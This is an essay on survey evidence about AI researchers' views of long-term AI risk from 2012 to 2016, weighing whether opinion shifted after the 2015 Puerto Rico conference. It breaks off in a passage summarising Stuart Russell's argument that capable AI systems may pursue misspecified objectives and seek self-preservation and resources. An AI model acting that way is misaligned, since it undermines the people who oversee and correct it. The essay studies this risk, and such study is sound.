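# Survey evidence on AI researchers' attitudes toward long-term risk, 2012 to 2016

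## The claim that AI researchers changed their minds in 2015

Between 2012 and 2016, two teams surveyed AI researchers about long-term risk, meaning the possibility that AI at or above human level does severe and lasting harm to humanity, up to extinction. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first survey in 2012 and 2013. Katja Grace, who studies the likely course of AI progress, ran the second with colleagues in 2016. The subject received unusual publicity in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit run almost entirely by volunteers, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss it. In December, one of FLI's writers declared that researchers' views had changed quickly. The two surveys are the obvious place to check that claim because one was done before 2015 and the other after.

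*Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking for causes to fund, argues that a very capable system could be dangerous even if it understood its designers and wished them no ill. It could do harm if it very effectively pursued a goal that they had got slightly wrong and, to achieve it, took resources that people need. Bostrom had made this case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had expressed similar concerns.

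Both survey teams used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they defined it differently. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This difference matters when comparing the surveys' results.

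### The conference, the letter and the money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grew out of a meeting in April 2014, when 33 people gathered at the home of MIT physicist Max Tegmark to talk about existential threats from technology, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. It held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. A week afterwards, Galef (2015) reported in *AI Conference* that the stated aim was to find promising directions for research that would secure the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) instead says the goal was to draw attention to the problems of advanced AI and "galvanize the world's talent to solve them". The later wording better fits a campaign to change minds.

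The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme, only part of which dealt with long-term risk. One long session covered AI and the economy, another how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and another law and ethics. The session closest to long-term risk was "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Its speakers were Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, which probably made the discussion franker. As a result, the public record is mostly a timetable, some slides and a group photograph, and it doesn't show what anyone believed on arrival.

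The annual report counts 79 participants, who were not a cross-section of AI research. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) cover economists, lawyers, philosophers and investors, alongside the founders of DeepMind and several well-known professors. At least ten of the people on that list worked at either the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Grace then worked. Both organisations already existed to study this risk, so these people did not need persuading.

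Most of the evidence for a change of mind comes from the open letter that followed. In the text that *AI Magazine* printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its signers recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and attached a document of research topics that ran from law and economics to computer security. In the letter, they did not say they were worried or mention extinction or machines smarter than people, so an AI researcher would have had little reason to disagree with it.

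*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reports that more than 70 people had signed the open letter by 11 January. The count was nearly 7,000 by the time the magazine went to press. The magazine's editor added that signers described themselves as computer scientists but also as journalists, filmmakers and health-care professionals, so the total is a poor guide to how many AI researchers signed. The names are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in machine learning, all appear near the top. GiveWell, whose staff had attended the conference, was uncertain how far the signers saw themselves as endorsing research on loss of control. It argued that either answer was a reason to take the risk seriously, since experts who had signed without meaning to endorse such research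 had evidently not engaged with the question. That may be sound advice for a funder, but it doesn't show what the signers thought.

Musk read the letter generously. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, as quoted in Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he announced a $10 million gift on 15 January for research along the lines the letter proposed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for proposals the same month. By the end of March it had about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and its reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals (FLI, 2015). On 1 July it announced 37 winners.

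Russell won $342,727 for work on giving machines the right objectives. Other grants went to research on AI systems that explain their decisions, on human control of weapons and on the economics of automation. By far the largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre. Grace's project AI Impacts got $49,310, which she expected to pay for another year of work (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). So each survey had an author who attended the conference and later won one of its grants. Neither survey came from a disinterested party, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

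Published totals for the grants differ. FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in this round. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, thought that good proposals would go unfunded at that level and added $1,186,000. That made $7,186,000, hence the "about $7M" in Tegmark (2015), *And the winners are…*, and the $7.1 million in the annual report. A headline figure of $11 million adds Open Philanthropy's money to Musk's whole gift, including the part that FLI held back for later. The 37 recommended grants add up to $6,704,830. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its page on the completed programme, gives the amount awarded as $6.5 million.

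The $7 million and $6.5 million figures probably differ because the first was a budget and the second was what the teams eventually received. The July figures were plans. Most of the payments in 2015 were first instalments, and FLI made the later ones conditional on a project's success, so a few cancelled instalments would be enough to reduce the total from $6.7 million to $6.5 million. This explanation is inferred from the payment terms, and the argument about researchers' opinions does not depend on it.

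### What the Institute's staff wrote

Conn (2015) made the strongest version of the claim in *The AI Wars*, a report published on 17 December 2015 about a symposium at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. Conn wrote that at the start of the year "few AI researchers were worried about AI safety, but that all changed quickly". In the last section, Conn acknowledged that many researchers "still aren't worried" and made the weaker claim that most now accepted the case for considering safety sooner rather than later.

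Two weeks later, Conn (2015) used a different verb in *2015*, the Institute's review of the year, writing that before the conference "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" and that by the end of it essentially everyone there had signed the letter. Not thinking about a risk is different from thinking about it and being unworried. This also complicates surveys, because people often answer with a number even if they have never considered the question.

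As evidence of its success, FLI says in the same review that a Washington Post article argued 2015 was the year the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream. The article is evidently Achenbach's *The A.I Anxiety*, which the Post published on 27 December 2015. In the excerpt that The Week reprinted, Achenbach writes that Bostrom's concerns "have gone mainstream", citing as evidence that the topic now came up at every technology conference. He says its rise was as much about media relations as about technology. He also reports that most full-time AI researchers, with a few exceptions, considered the fears premature, which contradicts the idea that most had come to share them.

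Conn's two articles run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Worry.** AI researchers came to think serious harm more likely, or more pressing, than they had before.
- **Support.** They came to favour research on making AI safe.
- **Respectability.** The subject became one that a researcher could raise, or apply for money to study, without embarrassment.

Support for research on AI risk can grow without researchers becoming more worried. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may well want somebody to work on it, just as householders insure against fires they don't expect. LeCun signed the letter, but at the December symposium he still treated human-level AI as too distant to spend time on. The respectability of the concern depends on what people believe their colleagues will accept, so it could rise without any private opinions changing, if enough researchers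 had already been concerned and only then felt able to admit it.

The events of 2015 are decent evidence of support among the researchers who signed or applied, and some evidence of respectability. They are weak evidence of a *change* in either, since nobody had offered these researchers such a letter or grant in 2012. Open Philanthropy described the grants as the first opportunity explicitly aimed at funding mainstream academic work on the subject. The letter and the grants provide almost no evidence about worry, which is the topic of Conn's opening sentence.

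### What a before-and-after test needs

To find out whether a group's opinion has changed, researchers would ideally ask the same population the same question twice. In practice, they draw respondents from a list of people called the *sampling frame*. The list might contain the members of a scientific society, researchers who published at a certain conference, or people who attended a workshop on human-level AI. People who choose to attend such a workshop probably take human-level AI more seriously than the average researcher who publishes on machine learning. If one survey uses the workshop list and a later survey uses the conference list, or the reverse, the results can suggest a shift in opinion even if nobody changed their mind. The membership of a single list also changes over time, as students join the field and older researchers leave.

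Survey results can also change because different people reply. The *response rate* is the share of people on the list who answer. A low rate does no harm if those who answer resemble those who don't, but if the two groups differ in their views, the result is *non-response bias*. Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers are worried about long-term risk, and that they find a questionnaire about it more interesting, so 60% of them answer, compared with 20% of the rest. The survey receives 18 worried replies and 14 unworried ones, which puts the share of worried researchers at 56%. Suppose the survey is repeated after a year of headlines has made the subject familiar to everyone, and 30% of each group answers. There are now 9 worried replies and 21 unworried ones, so measured concern falls to 30% even though none of the 100 researchers has changed their mind.

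The number of replies limits how small a change a survey can detect. If a survey gets *n* replies and a share *p* of them give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 20%, that is roughly 14 percentage points either way with 30 replies, and between 4 and 5 with 300. A comparison is subject to the uncertainty of both surveys, so a small "before" sample makes it imprecise however large the "after" sample is. The formula covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by a badly chosen list of people to survey or by non-response bias.

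The surveys must also be compared using the same summary figure. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and the *median* is the middle answer when they are sorted. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 42%. Their mean is 10% and their median is 2%. If the most worried researcher goes from 42% to 92%, the mean doubles to 20% and the median doesn't change. If instead the three least worried all move up to 5%, the median more than doubles, while the mean rises only to 12.4%. Either change could be reported as "researchers became more worried", but only the second reflects a change in what the typical researcher thinks. Comparing the mean from one survey with the median from another would be misleading, because the two can differ even when the answers are identical.

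Even a clear difference between two well-matched surveys would not show what caused it. Conn lists many possible causes besides the conference: the growing readership of *Superintelligence*, a second open letter on autonomous weapons, public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and the launch of OpenAI that December. AI was also improving, and that alone might have made researchers more worried. Ideally, a survey would include a comparison group of similar researchers whom the conference, the first open letter and the grants never reached, but few such researchers exist because the letter drew thousands of signatures and worldwide press coverage. Dates can still rule out some causes. For example, the Puerto Rico conference could not have caused a change in opinion that had already happened by the end of 2014.

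## The survey of 2012 and 2013 by Müller and Bostrom

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is the main evidence of what AI researchers thought before the Puerto Rico conference. From November 2012, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 answered. On average, respondents saw a 31% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity, which Müller and Bostrom summarised as "about one in three". Mainstream researchers in the survey gave a much lower figure. The average is higher because two thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

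### Who received the questionnaire

| Group | Members | Asked in | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | People at two Oxford meetings on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
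| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% |

Müller had organised the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki more than a year before he wrote to its participants. They were mostly theorists who did no technical work, and many doubted that progress in AI would be easy. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes them, based on the list of speakers, as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. The AGI group had nearly the opposite outlook. Its members thought that the field should return to its original aim of building machines with general intelligence, and most of them did technical work towards it. Müller and Bostrom announced the survey at the Oxford meetings and sent it about ten days later.

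EETN and TOP100 are closer to what most people would mean by "AI researchers". EETN admits only researchers who have published in the field. For TOP100, Müller and Bostrom took a citation ranking from Microsoft Academic Search, removed researchers who had died, and added others to bring the list back to 100. The ranking covered citations from all years, which favours long careers. The group was older than the average academic and heavily American.

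A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to each of them once and counted the answer in every group the person belonged to, so the 170 replies came from slightly fewer than 170 people.

Everyone except the Greek researchers in EETN got a personal link and up to two reminders. Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for EETN and had to use its mailing list, which may partly explain its 10% response rate. They thought response rates also depended on whether people knew them. People in PT-AI and AGI knew who was writing to them, while most of those in EETN and TOP100 had probably never heard of either man.

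In the letter to TOP100, Müller and Bostrom said that the questionnaire "will only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody" to answer. They asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". By their own standard, response rates of 29% and 10% are a failure. They deliberately kept loaded words such as "singularity" out of the questionnaire, but they mentioned in the letter that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That could have put off researchers who thought the whole subject silly.

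### What they asked

The questionnaire fit on one web page and opened with the definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have said whether "most" human professions meant the majority of professions or the professions most people work in.

Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to get respondents thinking about what it would take before they gave any dates. About 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% chose "never" on the next question, which asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Unless many people skipped that question, some respondents gave a date for HLMI just after saying that no method would help to build it. This suggests that some of them filled in the form in a hurry.

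For the timing question, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, and could choose any year up to 5000 or "never".

For the last two questions, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. In one, they asked how likely it was that within 2 years, and within 30 years, of that point there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". They called this superintelligence in the paper but did not use the term on the form. In the other, the impact question, they asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad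 (existential catastrophe)".

Respondents answered the impact question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so their answers overstate the overall risk seen by anyone who doubts that it will. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, sees a 5% chance of catastrophe overall. Müller and Bostrom also report the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence" and conclude that experts think superintelligence "quite possibly bad for humanity". But they had asked about HLMI, which by their definition need only match a typical human. Some respondents will have considered what might follow from HLMI, since the question concerned the long run, but others may have imagined only a world of very capable machines.

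### The answers by group

| | EETN | TOP100 | PT-AI | AGI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HLMI: median year** | | | | | |
| 10% likely | 2020 | 2024 | 2023 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 | 2048 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% likely | 2093 | 2070 | 2080 | 2065 | 2075 |
| **Superintelligence after HLMI: median probability** | | | | | |
| Within 2 years | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Within 30 years | 55% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
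| **Long-run impact of HLMI: mean probability** | | | | | |
| Extremely good | 31% | 20% | 17% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good | 30% | 40% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 6% | 8% | 18% | 24% | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed on when HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, and their dates for a 50% chance were no more than ten years apart. But the overall median for a 50% chance, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's median, and the other groups' medians were at least eight years later. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents chose "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, so the 90% dates are too early to represent the views of all respondents.

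Views on superintelligence differed more. The median AGI respondent gave it a 90% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 respondent gave it 50%. AGI respondents put 52% of their probability on the two extreme outcomes, good and bad, compared with 28% in TOP100, where "on balance good" received the most probability by a wide margin. Respondents in every group gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones.

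Müller and Bostrom noticed the split over impact and described it as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). This does not fit their account of the AGI group, most of whose members did technical work. Nor did PT-AI and AGI share a theory of AI, since many in PT-AI were sceptics and the AGI members were believers. Yet the two groups gave almost the same total for bad outcomes, 35% and 36%. The obvious similarity is that both had chosen to attend a meeting about AI in general, organised or hosted by Müller, Bostrom or both. That makes them a poor sample of the field, whether or not their interest in the subject makes them better judges of it.

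### How the figure of one in three arises

The figure depends on how many people from each group happened to answer. PT-AI and AGI together supplied 115 of the 170 replies. To find the average for the two groups combined, multiply each group's mean by its number of replies, add the results and divide by the total number of replies. For "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" together, this gives:

- PT-AI and AGI: (43 × 35 + 72 × 36) ÷ 115 ≈ 36%
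- EETN and TOP100: (26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 55 ≈ 20%

For "extremely bad" alone, meaning an existential catastrophe, the same calculation gives about 22% for the conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, and 7% for EETN and TOP100. Almost all of the disagreement is about this outcome, since the figures for "on balance bad" are nearly identical, at 14% and 13%.

The overall average of 31% depends on how the four groups are combined. Counting each group equally would reduce it to 28%, and weighting the groups by the number of people invited, which corrects for the unequal response rates, would reduce it to 25%. The four lists together do not make up any real population, so none of these averages is the true one. It is more sensible to treat this as four small surveys and ask what each one shows about the people on its list.

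"Extremely bad" is the more relevant answer for long-term risk as section one defined it, because a respondent who expected machines to cause lasting unemployment but not to threaten humanity's survival could reasonably have chosen "on balance bad". The average of 7% for "extremely bad" among the 55 respondents in EETN and TOP100 is therefore the closest thing to a pre-2015 estimate of mainstream concern.

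That average is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thought. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for timing and superintelligence, but means for impact. If 26 of the 29 TOP100 respondents had said 3% and the other three had said 50%, the mean would have been the published 8%. With so few replies, one person switching from 0% to 100% would move it by more than three points. The individual answers would show how lopsided the distribution was. Müller and Bostrom said they had put the raw data online, but the results page on the PT-AI website now refers readers to the published chapter.

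### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less inclined to reply. One example was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote talk at the PT-AI conference, but refused to take part in the survey. "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time," he wrote to them, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

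Dreyfus objected to being asked, so it would be a mistake to count him as putting the chance of catastrophe at 0%. The form gave respondents no way to express that objection except by ticking "never" for the dates and then answering an impact question that assumed the opposite. If many researchers felt as he did, the published averages describe only those who thought the questions made sense.

To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The one from PT-AI expected HLMI later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 expected it much earlier than the people who had already replied, with an average date of about 2025 for a 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom wrote that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment", but that they found no support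 for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

The check can settle very little, even on timing. Suppose that 60% of the TOP100 members who hadn't replied expected HLMI later than the group's median. Two people drawn at random from among them would still both expect it earlier about one time in six. These two weren't drawn at random, either. They answered after a personal appeal, so they probably have more in common with the earlier respondents than with the 25 people who still didn't reply. Müller and Bostrom did not try the exercise on EETN, where they couldn't tell who had replied, or on AGI, which supplied 42% of the answers and which they said already seemed biased in the opposite direction.

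The published comparison also covers only the timing question, so it does not show whether the researchers who did not respond were more or less worried. The 71 TOP100 authors who did not respond could have changed that group's result substantially. If they had given "extremely bad" an average of 2%, the figure for all 100 would have been under 4% instead of 8%. If they had given it 15%, the figure would have been 13%. The range of possibilities is wider still for EETN, where nine in ten did not respond.

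### What mainstream researchers thought in 2013

The survey is still useful for testing the claim that few AI researchers were worried at the start of 2015. Two mainstream groups, one Greek and one made up mostly of eminent senior academics, gave similar answers to the impact question. They expected HLMI to do good on the whole and gave existential catastrophe a low but not negligible probability. It would be hard to conclude from these answers that established researchers found long-term risk unthinkable two years before the conference.

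It would be just as hard to conclude that they were worried. People given five boxes to fill tend to put something in each, and 6% or 8% may reflect little more than reluctance to write zero. Respondents did claim to know the subject. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.9 on average, not far below the 6.3 they gave themselves for technical work in AI. But Müller and Bostrom published those ratings only for all four groups together, and expertise in forecasting the future of AI is not easy to verify.

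Müller and Bostrom also did not ask whether anyone should do research on making AI safe, how urgent such research was, or whether respondents would feel comfortable discussing the subject with colleagues. The survey therefore provides a rough baseline for how worried respondents were, but not for whether they supported safety research or considered it respectable. Müller and Bostrom argue in their conclusion that the results are reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence "before it is too late". This is their own inference from the probabilities, and a respondent who gave 8% could have disagreed with it.

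### Earlier soundings of opinion

People had been polling AI researchers about these dangers for forty years, mostly in smaller or less careful surveys. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The poll was three decades older than any other survey about human-level AI that Grace (2015) knew of when writing *Michie and overoptimism*.

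In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, the historian Rosamund Powell (2023) traces the questionnaire to a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence that Michie organised on Lake Como in June 1972. According to Powell, he gave the ten participants one copy for the first day and another for the last, so he seems to have planned his own before-and-after test. The participants' list of dangers included losing control of systems too complex to understand. They then signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but did not call for any action.

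Michie's categories don't convert into percentages, since one person's "substantial" might be 5% and another's 50%. He also did not say how many of the 67 answered the takeover question. Still, if about half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk, concern among AI researchers is much older than the campaign of 2015.

A vote in 2006, however, gives further reason to suspect that sceptics were missing from the 2012–13 replies, at least those who thought the question not worth asking. At AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller, who was there, later obtained the unpublished results. Müller and Bostrom report that of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. In their own survey,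 only 4% said there would never be a 50% chance of HLMI. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a more demanding standard than doing most jobs, which must account for some of the difference. But the AI@50 audience voted on handheld devices during the conference, so sceptics who would have ignored an emailed survey from two philosophers may well have taken part.

Two later polls drew on people already interested in general AI. For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked how likely a harmful outcome would be if the first such system came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. The answers showed no consensus. AI Impacts writes in *AGI-09 Survey* that the participants were probably selected for optimism about how soon general AI would arrive.

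The other poll was a direct forerunner of the 2012–13 survey. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms at an Oxford conference in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%, and used virtually the same five outcomes as the later impact question. Respondents put most weight on the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Many individuals gave a high probability to both, so the pattern did not come from averaging optimists with pessimists. The AGI group showed a milder version of it two years later, while the TOP100 group did not, which suggests that the pattern is typical of people who attend such conferences. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results with "a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected.

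Alexander Kruel took a different approach, emailing questions to academics and other experts from 2011 and publishing their answers on the community blog LessWrong. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, most of whom seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction. Kruel asked for the probability of extinction if AI were "badly done", and several still put it at about 1% or less. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." At the other extreme, the computer scientist Michael Dyer called the loss of human dominance a foregone conclusion.

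These answers are lower than the 6% and 8% from EETN and TOP100, although Kruel's condition should, if anything, have raised them. One possible reason is that Kruel published names with the answers, whereas Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity. A researcher might admit in private to a risk that would sound eccentric in public. But Kruel chose his interviewees informally and included people from outside AI, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers, so the comparison is only suggestive. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* also lists a question about how important it was to research the risks before anyone tried to build such a machine. None of the polls above included that question.

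The best evidence about support for safety research comes from a panel of the field's leaders. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. The 25 participants named in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, all prominent in machine learning. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were.

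In the same passage, Horvitz and Selman reported "a shared sense" that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. The signers of the 2015 open letter recommended similar research. The passage shows that leading researchers could favour such work six years earlier without being worried about catastrophe. The report is a summary by the two chairs and includes no vote, so some participants may have disagreed, on either side.

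Bart Selman discussed the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his talk at Puerto Rico. He recalled the mood of 2009 as one of careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed overhyped. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. This is one insider's impression, not a survey result. But if Selman was right, many of the researchers who changed their minds had done so before the conference.

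## The 2016 survey of machine learning authors by Grace and colleagues

Sixteen months after the Puerto Rico conference, Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans surveyed researchers who had recently published on machine learning. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. Nearly half thought society should give AI safety research more priority, but most thought one of the field's central problems was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

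The team, whose funders included the Future of Life Institute, published its results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* printed a version in 2018, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *Viewpoint*, with an identical abstract and therefore the same headline forecasts. Those forecasts are all about when machines will outperform people, and the abstract does not mention that the team also asked about catastrophe.

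### Who received the questionnaire

The list consisted of authors who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Two thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from people who were selected because they had attended a meeting about human-level AI, but nobody was put on this list for that reason. The symposium that Conn wrote about took place at NIPS 2015, so some of these authors may have heard the case for AI safety a few months before the survey.

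To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied, Grace and colleagues left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalled that they had probably mentioned only "progress in the field" and an offer of money. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had mentioned *Superintelligence* in their letter to TOP100. On the first page of the questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, Grace's team promised confidentiality and estimated that the survey would take 12 minutes. The team named its members and gave Grace and Salvatier's affiliation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, only on the last page. There it also told respondents that every tenth person would get $250, an average of $25 each.

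The questionnaire had seven numbered parts, and each person saw a random selection of the questions:

1. When HLMI, or the automation of all occupations, would arrive
2. How fast progress would be after HLMI
3. The impact question, in nearly the same words as Müller and Bostrom's
4. One of three sets: what drives progress in AI, how far the respondent's own subfield had come, or disagreements and misunderstandings about AI
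5. When AI would manage four narrow tasks, which the software drew from a list of 32
6. Either an argument by Stuart Russell or the priority of safety research
7. The respondent's work and how much thought they had given to these subjects

### How many people answered

Published response totals differ here too. Grace and colleagues report 352 responses in the paper, Grace counts 355 people who answered the impact question, and a table in the paper comparing respondents with non-respondents covers 406. The 352 cannot include everyone who answered at least one question, because 355 people answered a question in part three.

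Grace also wrote that three quarters of the people who agreed to take the survey got as far as the impact question, so about 470 started. The 406 probably include people who answered a few questions and gave up, and the 352 are probably those left after the team set aside incomplete or unusable responses. This is a guess from the arithmetic. The differences are too small to affect the results much, although using 406 would raise the response rate to 25%.

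The number of people who answered the safety questions matters more. The paper's table of results gives percentages for them but no counts. The Russell questions and the one about priority are both labelled "6 of 7" in the printout, which suggests that each respondent saw one or the other. Part four, which had three alternative sets of questions, supports this reading. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the fullest account of the answers, reports that 118 people responded to the item on misunderstandings, almost exactly a third of the 352 respondents.

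An even split in part six would have put about 176 people in each group, but the split may not have been even. On one of the Russell questions, 1.4% of respondents gave the most favourable answer. That figure matches two people out of roughly 140 or three out of roughly 215, but no whole number out of 176. For any of these group sizes, the margin of error on the main safety results is about six to eight percentage points either way, before allowing for non-response bias.

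### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The paper gives the median answers to the impact question. AI Impacts later published the means in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
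| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 80%, which isn't an error, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. The blogger Scott Alexander, who disclosed a personal tie to Grace when he discussed the survey on Slate Star Codex, listed "neutral" at 40%. That figure brings the total to 100% but doesn't match the paper's table.

At least half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, and a minority gave it a much higher one. Respondents were optimistic on the whole, and the median respondent gave each of the good outcomes a higher probability than both bad ones combined. As Grace pointed out, people who expect disaster do not necessarily support safety research, since they may think the situation is hopeless.

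In part two, the team asked about an intelligence explosion without using the term. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. The argument was that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half of the respondents put the chance that this was "broadly correct" at 40% or less, 21% considered it about even, and 29% put it above 60%.

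Respondents were more doubtful when asked for a probability for a particular period. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. For thirty years after HLMI, the medians rose to 80% and 50%. The middle half of the two-year answers ranged from 5% to 50% on the first question and from 1% to 25% on the second.

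Alexander was puzzled that researchers found the argument so much more plausible than their 10% forecast suggested, and wondered whether they knew what "intelligence explosion" meant. The questions they answered did not use that term. The argument they read assumed that AI already did nearly all the research, and it concerned the pace of technology over five years. The 10% forecast was about machines surpassing people at everything within two years. Someone could find the argument plausible and still think two years too short.

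### Russell's argument

The team took its account of the risk from Russell, who had published it on the website Edge. He was concerned that machines might become very good at making decisions, not that they might become conscious. His argument has two premises. First, a machine's *utility function*, the score it tries to maximize, may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any task.

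Russell then explains that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," he writes, comparing the result to the story of King Midas.

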